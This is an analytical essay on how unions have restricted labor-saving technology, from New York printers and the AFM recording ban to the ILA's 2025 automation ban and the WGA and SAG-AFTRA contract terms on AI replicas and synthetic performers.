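The union organized a large share of the hand compositors. Nonunion offices could buy the Linotype, but this gave them little advantage because the rule let covered employers use it too. The rule controlled who operated the machine, and printers were the people most likely to operate it well.

Another of the union's rules wasted labor by requiring printers to reset local advertisements that newspapers had received already set in type, then melt the new type down. Printers called this "bogus" work. In a 1960 union survey, 65 percent of the locals that replied had stopped doing it, and a later survey found only 2 to 5 percent still doing it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971). Some locals had informally exchanged it for coffee breaks, sick leave or other paid time off. Yet the rule stayed in the union's general laws through most of the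 1960s, so the text alone is a poor guide to how long the practice lasted.

New York's printers resisted the next generation of machines longest. A strike in 1962–63 shut the city's newspapers for 114 days and, according to TIME's *Newspapers*, hastened the closure of one of them, the *Mirror*. When the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, the union asked for half the savings in wages, and the publisher gave up the computer, TIME's *Unions* reported. A full cost-parity clause would take more than the union asked for, but the request was enough to stop a newspaper in poor financial health from using the computer.

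The printers' bargaining position weakened in May 1974. During a stoppage, the *Daily News* printed two million copies a day without them, according to History of Information. In July the union and the publishers agreed on an eleven-year contract that let the *Times* and the *Daily News* automate fully. The printers approved it by 1,009 votes to 41, TIME's *The Press* reported. In return, the publishers guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*. The *Times* kept running its 160 Linotypes until July 2, 1978.

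The printers' control of typesetting had lasted 85 years. How well such a guarantee holds up depends on the employer. Detroit's newspapers also promised their printers lifetime jobs in 1974. The printers' local joined a strike there in 1995. When the unions offered to return in February 1997, the newspapers locked them out, according to the CWA, by then the printers' union. By early 1999 the newspapers had called back 75 typographers, the World Socialist Web Site (1999) reported. The settlement that year offered buyouts to some workers, and management indicated it would not replace printers who quit or retired.

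### The recording ban of 1942–44

On August 1, 1942, James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, forbade the union's members to make any more recordings. Radio stations and jukebox owners were using records in place of live musicians, and record companies had no legal way to stop them. Unlike most of the restrictions in today's contracts, the ban was a union's order to its own members, made without any employer's agreement.

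The union represented nearly all skilled players. It had about 136,000 members (Defrancesco, 2022), and the Boston Symphony was the only important group outside it (*1942-1944*, 2007). Record companies had stockpiled recordings before the ban. They also tried to use musicians and studios in Cuba and Mexico but failed, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which grew out of the dispute. A wartime shortage of shellac, the material used for records, limited what any company could sell.

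In February 1943 the union offered to end the ban in exchange for a royalty on each record, to be paid into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused and asked the National War Labor Board to order the musicians back to work, as Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* recounts. The board's orders and an appeal from President Roosevelt both failed, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *American Federation of Musicians*.

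Competition between the record companies helped the union. Decca signed in September 1943, and smaller companies followed. RCA and Columbia held out until November 1944. The government had begun to ease its limits on shellac that summer, and the two companies feared that Decca would flood the market and take their customers, according to WorldHistory.us. Contrary to the erosion argument, the companies outside the agreement were at a disadvantage, because they could not make new records without the union's members. A company that generates music with software does not face that obstacle.

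The royalty ranged from a quarter of a cent to two cents a record and eventually covered more than 600 labels. It lasted far longer than the ban, with one early interruption. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which tightened federal limits on unions, forced the companies to stop paying into a union-controlled fund. Petrillo banned recording again for most of 1948, until the two sides agreed on an independently run fund. By 1971 that fund had paid out almost $100 million, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported, and it still supports free concerts.

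The money did little to replace lost jobs. In fiscal 1969 the fund employed 396,700 musicians for 35,970 free performances. It allocated $7.37 million the following year, less than $20 for each musician employed in fiscal 1969. Demand for live music had been falling since the turn of the century, and neither the ban nor the fund reversed that. The players on the records received none of the royalties until 1964, after some West Coast musicians had broken away from the union. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), an article from the union's New York local, Local 802 AFM, calls Petrillo the "enemy" of the recording musicians, who lost millions of dollars in wages during the first ban.

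### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire and the boiler. A diesel has neither, but American railroads had agreed to carry a fireman on most diesels. The rule exempted rail yard engines with less than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels. In 1947 the Pennsylvania Railroad was running three yard engines of 88,000 pounds without firemen, and the union held a strike vote, according to the *PEB 061 Report* of the Presidential Emergency Board, a panel that presidents appoint in serious rail disputes. The union later sought to abolish the exemption.

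Few union restrictions have covered more of an industry than the railroad firemen's. The Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 164 Report* found that the firemen's union represented more than 99 percent of firemen on the large railroads, which employed about 93 percent of the industry's workers. The competitors it did not bind were truckers, airlines and others selling other kinds of transport. They were taking business from the railroads, but the cost of firemen can explain only a small part of this. The union represented about 27,800 people, or 4.1 percent of the large railroads' employees. If labor was half of all costs and firemen earned average pay, removing them all would have cut costs by about 2 percent.

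Firemen's wages were a small share of the railroads' costs, but this did not protect their jobs, which fits Hicks's qualification to Marshall's rule. The railroads believed firemen had no work left to do and could be removed at no cost. The union argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer.

A presidential commission recommended changes, but its findings were not binding and its union members objected. With a national strike approaching, Congress passed a law on August 28, 1963, that sent the dispute to binding arbitration. According to the Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 177 Report*, Congress had never before required arbitration to prevent a national rail strike. On November 26, the arbitrators ruled that the railroads had to keep only 10 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Firemen with ten years' service kept their jobs for life, and those with less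 received up to five years' protection or severance pay.

The award expired after two years, and in 1969 the parties were still arguing in a federal appeals court about which staffing rules applied. High union coverage had kept nonunion railroads from undercutting the rule. It also meant a strike could stop the country's trains, which is why Congress stepped in.

### The West Coast dock agreement of 1960

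Before 1960, work rules on the Pacific docks limited how much cargo a crane could lift at once, required longshoremen to handle some cargo more than once, and set the size of work gangs. The rules were meant to create as many jobs as possible, and the ports had the highest dock costs in the United States, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Leaders of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) expected machines to reduce the work, so they decided to give up the rules while employers would still pay to end them.

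The buyer was the Pacific Maritime Association, a multiemployer association. Its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use labor-saving devices and said that the rules no longer required "the hiring of unnecessary men". It kept some protections, such as requiring employers that brought machines into a ship's hold to keep at least four men there and not speed up the work to an onerous pace.

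Employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a jointly run fund. The annual payment came to about 21 cents for each hour longshoremen worked in 1960. The fund paid for early retirement, death and disability benefits, and a weekly pay guarantee that applied if new methods reduced a man's hours but not if trade slumped. If the union stopped work in violation of the agreement, employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day.

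Hours did not fall enough to trigger the guarantee during the first agreement. At the 1966 renewal, the union gave up the guarantee and divided the unused money among eligible members, who received $1,223 each. The employers added $34.5 million to the fund and secured further changes to the rules. Hours fell later, and by 1970 they were 17 percent below their 1960 level. The number of registered longshoremen fell by 15 percent between the start of 1960 and the start of 1971.

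The ILWU also faced outside competition from companies that had opened stations just off the docks, where members of another union packed and unpacked shipping containers. The ILWU's leaders admitted that they had underestimated how fast containers would spread. In 1969 they won an agreement to bring this container work back to the docks or nearby. Dockworkers on the Atlantic coast responded to the same threat with container royalties and the Rules on Containers. In July 1971 the ILWU went on strike. A version of the guarantee survives in the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, which promises a weekly income to eligible longshore workers who can't find full-time work, including those who lose it to technology.

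### What ended the restrictions

| Restriction and end date | Text | Obedience | Coverage | Work and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York printers' control of typesetting, 1974 | Survived 85 years, then sold | Strong enough to block a computer at the *Post* | Printers at the major newspapers stayed union | 1,785 jobs guaranteed |
| Recording ban, 1944 | Lifted in return for royalties | Held for 27 months | Nearly all leading musicians | Live work kept declining |
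| Firemen on diesels, 1963 | Overridden by arbitrators | Disputes over light yard engines | Almost complete on railroads, but other transport grew | 90 percent of freight and yard jobs marked for removal; long-serving firemen kept theirs |
| Pacific dock work rules, 1960 | Sold | Strict enough to raise costs | High on the docks; container work later moved off them | Hours fell 17 percent in ten years |

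Nonunion competitors in the same trade did not directly end any of these restrictions. The unions sold three of them, and the government removed the fourth. Substitutes did more damage. Records had replaced live musicians before the ban began, and other forms of transport took work from the railroads regardless of what the firemen did.

This is weaker evidence against the erosion argument than it seems, because all four unions had high coverage. Dowrick and Spencer would expect strong restrictions in such sheltered trades, and the cases are little guide to what happens when a union covers a third of a market. The threat of competition may also have influenced the sales, since an employer that expects to lose business will pay more to remove a rule, and a union that expects this loss has more reason to sell.

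The printers sold their restrictions under pressure from an employer their contract covered, rather than from competitors. The *Daily News* had shown that it could produce its newspaper during a stoppage, so a strike had lost much of its force even though the contract was intact. AI could weaken unions in the same way wherever it lets managers keep a business running without the staff.

### Whether a restriction that ends has failed

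These restrictions protected people who already had jobs but failed to preserve their occupations. The West Coast guarantee covered "present" fully registered men "minus attrition", so it shrank as they left. Some younger longshoremen called it an "old man's contract". A young New Yorker who might have become a printer in 1980 got nothing from the 1974 guarantee. The union also ended up smaller, with less power in its next negotiation.

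Even the protected workers may get less than they were promised. The Canadian study found that some employers gave displaced workers duties so unpleasant that they quit. Dowrick and Spencer note that a firm and its union often cannot make credible promises about wages after a new technology arrives. This helps explain why the dockworkers wanted money in a fund with union trustees rather than only a promise, which was all Detroit's printers had from the newspapers.

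These restrictions arguably succeeded, compared with what would have happened without them. New York's publishers offered guaranteed jobs because the printers had a contractual right to refuse automation. Without that right, many printers would probably have lost their jobs within a few years. A restriction that delays a machine until a 55-year-old can retire meets that worker's needs, and the cost to the employer may be modest because the payments end when the protected group retires.

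The second answer seems better for the workers named in the deals, but it does not make the restriction last. The New York agreement might be a reasonable model for a union that mainly wants to protect its current members, but it offers little reassurance to one that wants the occupation to survive.

The best time for a union to trade away its restrictions on machines is hard to judge. The dockworkers made their deal early, when no ship could load without them but before anyone knew how much money containers would save. The printers waited until a newspaper had published without them and still won lifetime jobs, though for only 1,785 people.

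## Port agreements on automation and the ports outside them

The dockworkers' contract on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, which runs until September 30, 2030, still bans fully automated terminals. Such a ban ought to be easier to sustain at ports than in most industries, because a ship carrying furniture to New Jersey has to unload nearby. A cheaper terminal in Rotterdam can't take that work, whereas software anywhere can narrate an audiobook. If outside competition undermines restrictions at ports, it probably does so almost everywhere.

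The workers belong to the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). Their employers bargain through USMX, whose members include ocean carriers, terminal operators and local port associations.

### The 2024 strike and the settlement

In June 2024, well before the strike, the ILA suspended talks, saying that Maersk and its sister company APM Terminals were using gates that processed trucks without ILA labor. Steel Market Update (2024) reported that the union had found the gates at Mobile, Alabama, and called them a violation of the contract then in force.

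The ILA struck from October 1 to 3, 2024, its first coastwide strike since 1977. The strike ended with a tentative deal to raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63 over six years. The two sides extended the old contract to January 15 and postponed negotiations on automation, according to Fortune (2024). In November, USMX proposed wording that would allow semi-automated equipment. The union rejected it and broke off talks again, Angell (2024) reported in *Zero automation tolerance*. In December, President-elect Donald Trump publicly sided with the union.

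The longshoremen's union and port employers reached a tentative agreement on January 8, 2025, a week before the deadline. Wiseman (2025), in *U.S. longshoremen have reached a tentative agreement with ports and shippers*, cited an unnamed source who said the ports had gained more freedom to modernize but would have to hire new workers when they did. Lloyd's List (2025) reported that a speaker at a March conference said the employers had traded their automation demands for new language on technology. FreightWaves reported in *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* that nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the contract, and put the cost of the three-day strike to the American economy at up to $2 billion.

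Published counts of the workers involved range from 24,000 to more than 85,000. FreightWaves reports 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, while Wiseman counts 45,000 strikers. The ILA told the Labor Department that it had 47,412 members, according to DredgeWire, but its website says it represents upwards of 85,000 people, including some on the Great Lakes, on rivers and in Puerto Rico. The contract covers only container ships and roll-on/roll-off ships, which carry vehicles, so 24,000 is probably closest to the number of people whose jobs the automation rules protect. The 45,000 figure is roughly the union's total membership as reported in its federal filing.

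### What Article XI forbids

Article XI of USMX's *Master Contract* bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that lift containers on and off ships.

The definition of full automation is narrow, because one person who watches twenty driverless trucks on a screen and steps in when one gets stuck is interacting with them. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* takes the clause to rule out a terminal like Long Beach Container Terminal in California, where driverless vehicles and automated cranes have replaced human operators. The union surely intended this, but an employer could argue before an arbitrator that the clause allows such a terminal.

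Anything short of full automation has to go through a procedure. The employer can't introduce new technology until it has agreed with the union on staffing and job protections, or has completed these steps:

1. Before buying anything, the employer writes to the two co-chairs of a New Technology Committee and to the affected local unions. The letter describes the technology, its effects and the proposed staffing.
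2. The employer and the locals have 120 days to reach an agreement, which the co-chairs then review within 30 days. The employer may demonstrate the technology during the talks, normally for no more than 30 days.
3. If the local talks fail, the committee, which has three members from each side, has 30 days to settle the remaining issues.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days.
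5. The arbitrator rules within 30 days of the end of the arbitration, and the ruling binds both sides.

A full dispute therefore takes about seven months, plus the hearing. The result applies only to one port or terminal, so a company that wants the same system in six ports may have to negotiate six times. A minor change that affects neither staffing nor job functions can skip this process if both co-chairs agree.

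This is stronger than an ordinary notice-and-bargain clause, under which an employer may refuse to agree. But it doesn't give the union a veto, because an employer can take a deadlock to arbitration. The text leaves unclear whether an arbitrator could reject a machine altogether or only decide how many people should work with it.

A seven-month wait matters little for a crane that takes two years to arrive and then works for decades, but it matters more for software that improves every few months. Article XI doesn't mention AI, but it covers software as well as machinery, so a terminal would need to go through the procedure for an AI system that took over part of a clerk's job.

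### Audits and penalties

The ILA can ask for an audit of any technology that has been through the procedure. The two sides choose an outside auditor, who checks whether the technology works as the employer said it would. An operator that breaks Article XI must pay $10,000 a day into the local container royalty fund, which benefits the workers.

The penalty comes to $3.65 million a year, or about the annual base pay of 32 longshore workers at the current top rate of $54 an hour. It would easily deter a terminal from breaking the rules to eliminate five jobs, but a terminal that could eliminate a hundred might find it cheaper to pay.

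The threat of a stoppage is more serious. If an operator violates Article XI and refuses to acknowledge it, the ILA may withhold labor despite its promise not to strike during the contract. An operator that admits the violation and pays does not trigger that clause, but the union could still file a grievance and refuse to serve the operator if the operator ignored the final decision.

### One operator per yard crane

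The hardest issue was yard cranes, which straddle the stacks of containers behind the dock and move boxes between ships, trucks and trains. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, the cranes travel part of the way without human input. A worker lifts and places the containers by video, so the employer can assign several cranes to one person, according to Labor Notes. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, was still campaigning against semi-automated cranes in December 2024, according to FreightWaves' *Union, employers resume war of words in East Coast port contract dispute*, but the union accepted them with conditions a month later.

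New yard cranes may be operated remotely, but an ILA member must control the horizontal and vertical movement of containers when the crane serves a ship or a truck. While a terminal is handling both ships and trucks, it needs at least one operator per crane.

Suppose one person could run four cranes without the rule. A yard with 36 cranes would then need nine operators, but the rule requires 36. The 27 extra operators cost about $11,700 per eight-hour shift at the top rate, before benefits. However good the software is, the employer needs as many operators during those hours as a conventional yard with one per crane.

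However, the rule has large gaps. When a terminal serves only ships, staffing depends on local negotiations that the ILA and USMX must both approve. The contract sets no minimum staffing for hours when cranes serve only trucks or rearrange the stacks overnight. It also freezes staffing on the cranes already in use.

Labor Notes reported that employers had promised to add one job for every semi-automated crane, including existing ones, but Article XI contains no such promise. Labor Notes wrote before the contract became public and said the new jobs in New Jersey would be in maintenance, so it may have been describing a local arrangement. The text also doesn't include the hiring duty that Wiseman's source described. Employers must settle staffing before they introduce a technology, which could lead to new jobs but doesn't guarantee any.

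### The dispute in Virginia

The first public fight over the new contract was about yard cranes in Norfolk, where the Virginia Port Authority is adding 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. The staffing minimum would apply to fewer than a quarter of the 152 cranes.

In August 2025 the ILA sued the authority and its chief executive. The union said that the port had gone ahead without consulting it, and that Virginia had been "the most resistant" of the ports to the technology rules, as quoted in The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation, Efficiency*. As a state agency, the authority is forbidden by Virginia law to bargain with unions. A separate operating company, Virginia International Terminals, is a member of USMX and is bound by the contract. Angell's *ILA suing Virginia port, chief executive over rollout of new rail cranes* reports the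 union's argument that the authority had pushed this company into breaking the contract.

A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, mainly for technical reasons, and left the union free to file again. Chirls wrote in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* that the judge acknowledged the union's account of the facts. At that stage of a lawsuit, though, judges usually assume the plaintiff's account is true without deciding whether it is.

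Meanwhile, six more cranes arrived on November 9, 2026, and the port expects to finish the project in spring 2027, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port of Virginia North Berth Progresses with Arrival of New RTGs* (2026). The port had bought them in 2023, before the current contract required employers to complete the procedure first, so an arbitrator might have trouble deciding how much of Article XI applied. The article's staffing rule does apply, because it covers any crane deployed after the signing.

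No audit or arbitration award under Article XI seems to have become public by December 2026. Employers may be complying with the article, or the two sides may be settling disputes privately.

### Container royalties

The ILA has charged employers for a labor-saving technology since 1960. Before containers, longshoremen loaded cargo piece by piece, but a container could arrive already packed by someone else. In November 1960, an arbitration board decided that shipping companies should pay for each ton that non-ILA labor had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate was higher for ships that saved more labor, rising from 35 cents on an ordinary ship to 70 cents on one partly converted for containers and $1 on one with more of its space fitted for them.

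Carriers still pay that dollar, plus royalties added in 1971 and 1977 and several newer charges. The standard rates now add up to $5.60 a ton, or $56 for a container holding ten tons. Some of the money supplements workers' wages each year, and much of the rest pays for health care and other benefits. Under the previous contract, employers kept half of the royalties above a tonnage limit. Labor Notes reported that the new deal restored payment on the full tonnage, which could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker at the busiest ports.

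Unlike a cost-parity clause, the royalty was never high enough to cancel the savings from containers, which probably explains much of its survival. Consumer prices have also risen more than tenfold since 1960, so the original dollar is now a far lighter burden. Because the payments grow with cargo, workers gain when a port handles more of it, even if each ton needs less labor.

Outside competition has nevertheless reduced the charge. In 2015 the ILA and USMX cut it from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents for Caribbean cargo at ports from Jacksonville to Texas. They wrote in the contract that the full charge affected the ability of carriers using ILA workers to compete on certain routes. A fixed charge per ton is probably a larger share of the cost of a short, cheap voyage than of one from Asia. The reduction began as an experiment, with a review after 18 months, and the current contract keeps it until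 2030.

Other parts of the contract make similar allowances. Cargo that passes through an American port between two foreign countries is exempt from royalties, presumably because it could easily go through a port somewhere else. Part of the charge subsidizes stations where ILA members pack and unpack containers, so that the stations can compete with local firms. A port can get a new exemption only if it is "absolutely essential to the preservation of the existence of the ILA workforce" there. Article XI's two bans have no such exceptions, which suggests that competition has so far weakened the charge on technology more than the bans.

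### Where else the cargo could go

West Coast terminals are the most important outsiders, since a container from Shanghai to Chicago can land there and continue by rail. Their workers belong to a separate union, the ILWU, whose 2008 contract allowed full automation. That contract followed the approach of the union's 1960 agreement, and the current one still forbids the union from interfering with labor-saving devices.

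In practice these outsiders are less free to automate than their contract suggests. Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that pressure from the ILWU has slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach "to a snail's pace". Terminals need construction permits from public port commissions, and a 2019 application by APM Terminals led to protests that disrupted the commission's meetings. Port sources now believe a terminal has to win the union's support before it applies, as Long Beach Container Terminal did. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped automated port equipment from drawing power from the state's grid. The ILWU also defends particular tasks through arbitration. In November 2025 its Local 63 won a ruling that clerks, not a planning system, must apply certain codes to containers at the APM terminal in Los Angeles.

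The ILA's contract has no force in California, but another union is holding back the competing ports there, which gives the ILA some protection it didn't negotiate.

Ports in Canada and Mexico are also possible substitutes, especially for goods going to the middle of the United States. Vancouver, Prince Rupert, Montreal and Halifax have rail connections to the Midwest. These ports are much less useful for a warehouse in New Jersey, because the extra overland transport can easily cost more than a cheaper terminal saves.

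Highly automated ports such as Rotterdam and Singapore mostly serve different customers from American ports, but American employers cite them as evidence that the country is falling behind. Harold Daggett, the ILA's president, has tried to restrict them too, by proposing that dockworkers around the world refuse to work for shipping companies that use automated equipment, according to *Robots On the Loading Dock*. The same few carriers call at ports worldwide, so a boycott could reach terminals that no American contract covers. The ILA was still campaigning in February 2026, when its *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026) attacked carriers for pushing automation and AI into ports.

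Shippers seem to move cargo between coasts more readily because they fear a strike than because of terminal costs. In late 2022, during long contract talks on the West Coast, the Port of New York and New Jersey overtook Los Angeles for several months as the country's busiest container port. The Journal of Commerce reports that West Coast ports still worry that another labor conflict would send more of their business to the East and Gulf coasts. That would move cargo away from the coast with the most automation. The loss isn't always permanent. Los Angeles and Long Beach each reported record volumes for September 2026, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026).

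This makes striking a risky way for the ILA to defend its contract. An importer might tolerate slightly higher charges in Savannah for years but switch to ports on another coast after a week of disruption.

### Are automated ports cheaper or faster?

If automation doesn't give outsiders much of an advantage, the ban costs covered employers little and competition has little to work with.

The New York Sun reports that the Port of New York and New Jersey moves about 58 containers an hour, compared with averages of 79 to 113 at some Asian ports, and blames union staffing rules. But a port can also move more containers per hour by putting more cranes on each ship or serving larger ships, so comparing individual cranes is more informative. *Robots On the Loading Dock* gives up to 30 containers an hour for automated cranes in Rotterdam and 25 to 28 for manual ones, an advantage of 20 percent at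 most.

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that all ten of the largest American container ports used some automation and that its effects varied. However, port insiders widely regard the automated Long Beach Container Terminal as the most efficient in its harbor. It is one terminal, and a very modern one, so automation may not be the only reason.

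A terminal can save on wages by employing fewer people even if it moves containers no faster, but employers emphasize the shortage of land. USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) argues that ports have little room to expand and need technology to move more cargo through the space they have. Semi-automated cranes, which Article XI allows, can stack containers more densely. The Norfolk project should give the terminal's North Berth a capacity of 1.4 million standard 20-foot containers a year.

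So employers may be able to get most of the extra capacity they want without full automation. They mainly give up the savings on operators' wages, and so far that cost seems small enough to pass on or absorb.

### How well the contract has lasted

The 2018 contract already banned equipment "devoid of human interaction", as FreightWaves' *ILA* reported, so the central phrase has survived a renewal and a strike. The union backed down only from its demand to keep semi-automated equipment out altogether.

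It is harder to judge whether employers have followed the rules. The ILA has accused employers of breaking them in Mobile and Norfolk, and in Norfolk the cranes were installed anyway. Nobody seems to have accused a terminal of breaking the ban on full automation.

Coverage is high, and the contract helps keep it that way. The ILA may refuse to work the ships of a carrier that doesn't sign, so it is difficult for carriers to use the union's ports without accepting the rules. There is no clear sign that automated ports elsewhere have taken a significant share of the cargo, although the royalty cut shows that covered carriers were vulnerable on Caribbean routes.

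Pay has risen sharply, and the union's membership grew by 15 percent between 2020 and the eve of the strike, according to DredgeWire. The ban may explain little of that growth, because the number of registered longshore workers on the more automated West Coast rose by 12 percent over about the same period. Union membership and registered workers are slightly different measures, but the similar increases suggest that growing trade mattered more to employment in those years than the difference between the two contracts. A long slump in trade would be a much harder test of the ban, because employers would have fewer containers over which to spread the cost of operators they no longer needed.

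## What writers and performers have won in film, advertising and games

Films, advertisements and video games can be made almost anywhere, so geography protects agreements in these industries much less than it protects port agreements. Their AI terms have also been harder to renew than the dockworkers' ban, because the technology changed so much between contracts. The Screen Actors Guild–American Federation of Television and Radio Artists (SAG-AFTRA) represents about 160,000 performers and broadcasters. Its 2023 film contract defined generative AI using the examples of ChatGPT, Midjourney and DALL-E 2, which made text and still images. Its 2025 advertising contract added Sora, Veo and ElevenLabs, which make video and speech.

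Hollywood's writers and actors won their AI terms in 2023, after months on strike, and renewed them with the AMPTP in 2026 without striking. The renewal kept the terms intact and made the actors' terms noticeably stronger. It is harder to tell whether covered employers obey them. AI films by outsiders, serials made for phones and production abroad could also reduce the share of work the contracts cover, even while the contracts stay in place.

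### The writers' terms

In 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) bargained more over pay and credit than over whether studios could use AI. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains that, under the central rule, AI is not a writer and its output does not count as "literary material", the contract's term for writers' work.

If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires someone to fix it, the studio could save money by calling the job a rewrite, which usually pays less than a first draft. The rule prevents this by treating the person as the screenplay's first writer. The AI draft might still save time, but it can't reduce the writer's minimum pay or share of the credit. This is close to a cost-parity clause, but it applies only to AI material that nobody has published or exploited. A studio might therefore argue that an AI-generated story it had put online first was legitimate source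 material.

Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't make them use it. The company must also tell writers when material it gives them was wholly or partly generated by AI. These terms do not set how many writers a studio must hire or for how long.

The 2026 agreement runs until May 1, 2030. According to the summary by WGA, it preserves all the 2023 protections and adds a duty that applies when companies license scripts for AI training. The exact wording is in WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026). A company must notify the guild in writing, and meet to discuss the license if the guild asks, when all of these conditions hold:

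- the company licenses the scripts to a firm it isn't affiliated with;
- that firm pays for them;
- the AI system is commercially available to the public;
- the purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

A studio therefore owes no notice under this clause when it trains its own model on its scripts or licenses them to a sister company. Even when the duty applies, the company can still grant the license. The two sides discuss "remuneration, if any", so writers have no guaranteed share. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* fairly described the guild's summary as light on AI.

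The guild's more urgent problem was its health fund, which was under strain because the industry had contracted, leaving fewer writers with work, while the cost of care had risen 13 percent a year since 2019. The guild won a projected $321 million in extra contributions to the fund and accepted a first-year raise of only 1.5 percent in most minimum rates. A union bargaining from that position would probably have struggled to keep AI terms that were expensive for the studios, so the terms may have survived partly because they cost the studios little.

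A staffing rule that doesn't mention AI could end up protecting more work, because it applies however good the software becomes. Some television series must employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner. From January 2027, that requirement extends to pay television and high-budget streaming series whose writers' rooms overlap with production for up to three weeks.

The guild's contract also reserves its right to argue that training AI on scripts is unlawful. In October 2026, the guild joined briefs supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

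### What the actors won in 2023

Actors have to worry about both synthetic performers and digital replicas, which copy an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) gave them much stronger protection against replicas than against synthetic performers.

A studio had to give an actor 48 hours' notice before a scan, or notice at hiring if the actor was hired later than that. It also needed a separately signed consent with a "reasonably specific description" of how it would use the digital replica. If the studio used the replica in scenes the actor would otherwise have played, it had to pay the actor for the days they would have worked. The actor also earned residuals, the payments performers receive when a film or program is shown again or in a new market.

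The studio didn't need consent, however, if a scene remained "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", or if the studio altered an actor's mouth and voice to dub a film into another language. Actors paid above certain thresholds received nothing extra for a replica's work, presumably because their fees were high enough to cover it.

Background actors won something closer to a staffing minimum. Their contract covers a set number of them each day, and studios may not use replicas to avoid hiring that many. Under one of the contract's two schedules, the number rose from 22 to 25 on a television production and from 57 to 85 on a film. Beyond that number, a studio may use replicas if it has the required consent and isn't using a replica to avoid hiring the person it depicts.

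The rule on synthetic performers was an ordinary notice-and-bargain clause. A studio that used a synthetic performer in place of a human had to tell the union and negotiate over "appropriate consideration, if any". The contract set no criteria for when a studio could make this substitution, and a studio that bargained in good faith might have paid nothing.

### How the 2026 film contract changed them

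The 2026 agreement runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes, most of which close gaps in the 2023 text.

| Use of AI | 2023 terms | 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Definition required the actor's physical participation | Same protection as a scanned replica |
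| Replica the studio did not create | Consent, with pay left to negotiation | Consent, at least the day rate, and residuals |
| Dubbing with a replica | No consent | Consent, for films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027 |
| Replica during a strike | No specific rule | Forbidden if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Licensing performances for AI training | Regular meetings on pay, if any | Notice and discussion of certain paid licenses |
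| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Value test, bargaining schedule and open-ended damages |

A smaller change narrows the meaning of "scripted". Because a studio needed no consent for alterations that matched the script, it could have written a new scene after filming and claimed that the altered performance followed it. The exception now covers only a script that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene.

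The strike rule makes it harder for studios to keep producing during a strike. New York's printers lost because their employer could publish without them, as it showed in 1974. A studio can't finish a film with replicas of striking actors if that use requires their consent. The rule doesn't mention synthetic performers, so a studio that replaced strikers with them would apparently face only the general restrictions on synthetic performers.

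The restrictions on synthetic performers are the most important part of the renewal. Studios state that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A digital replica can count as human performance for this purpose, so the studio has to show that the synthetic performer adds value a replica could not.

If a director wants a character to fall from a cliff, a synthetic performer or a replica of a stunt performer could do it equally convincingly without risking an actor's life. For the replica, the person it copies would have to consent and be eligible for pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap in *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that the two technologies differ very little in what they can do, which he thinks considerably narrows the permitted uses of synthetic performers. They might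 still be allowed to play characters who are artificial in the story.

According to TheWrap's sources, the contract does not define "significant additional value". A studio could argue that a cheap synthetic cast added value to the film by freeing money for better effects. An arbitrator might well reject that as merely a cost saving, but the published summary doesn't rule the argument out.

If a studio breaks these commitments, the union can take it to arbitration and seek damages that aren't limited to what a human would have earned. This is an improvement because, with damages capped at a performer's pay, a studio that broke the rule and lost would have paid roughly what obeying would have cost.

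### The rejected "Tilly tax"

Before the talks, many people expected the union to propose another way to discourage synthetic performers, which would require a studio that used one to pay into a fund whatever a union member would have earned in the role. This cost-parity clause became known as the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, a widely publicized AI-generated actress.

Two studio sources told TheWrap that studios would not agree to the payment because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have generally resisted writing rules for technology before they have a record of using it, and this reluctance contributed to the breakdown over AI in 2023.

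This reason isn't very convincing on its own, because the tax would have cost studios nothing if they had no plans to use synthetic performers. They may have wanted to keep synthetic performers cheap in case they used them later, or feared that a tax agreed now would be hard to remove. A tax also has a disadvantage for actors, since a studio that paid it could presumably use as many synthetic performers as it liked.

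Crabtree-Ireland argues that the clause the union got will discourage studios in another way, through delay and uncertainty. The union expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month, which a producer has to fit around soundstages, locations and other actors' schedules. Nobody yet knows how an arbitrator will read the value test.

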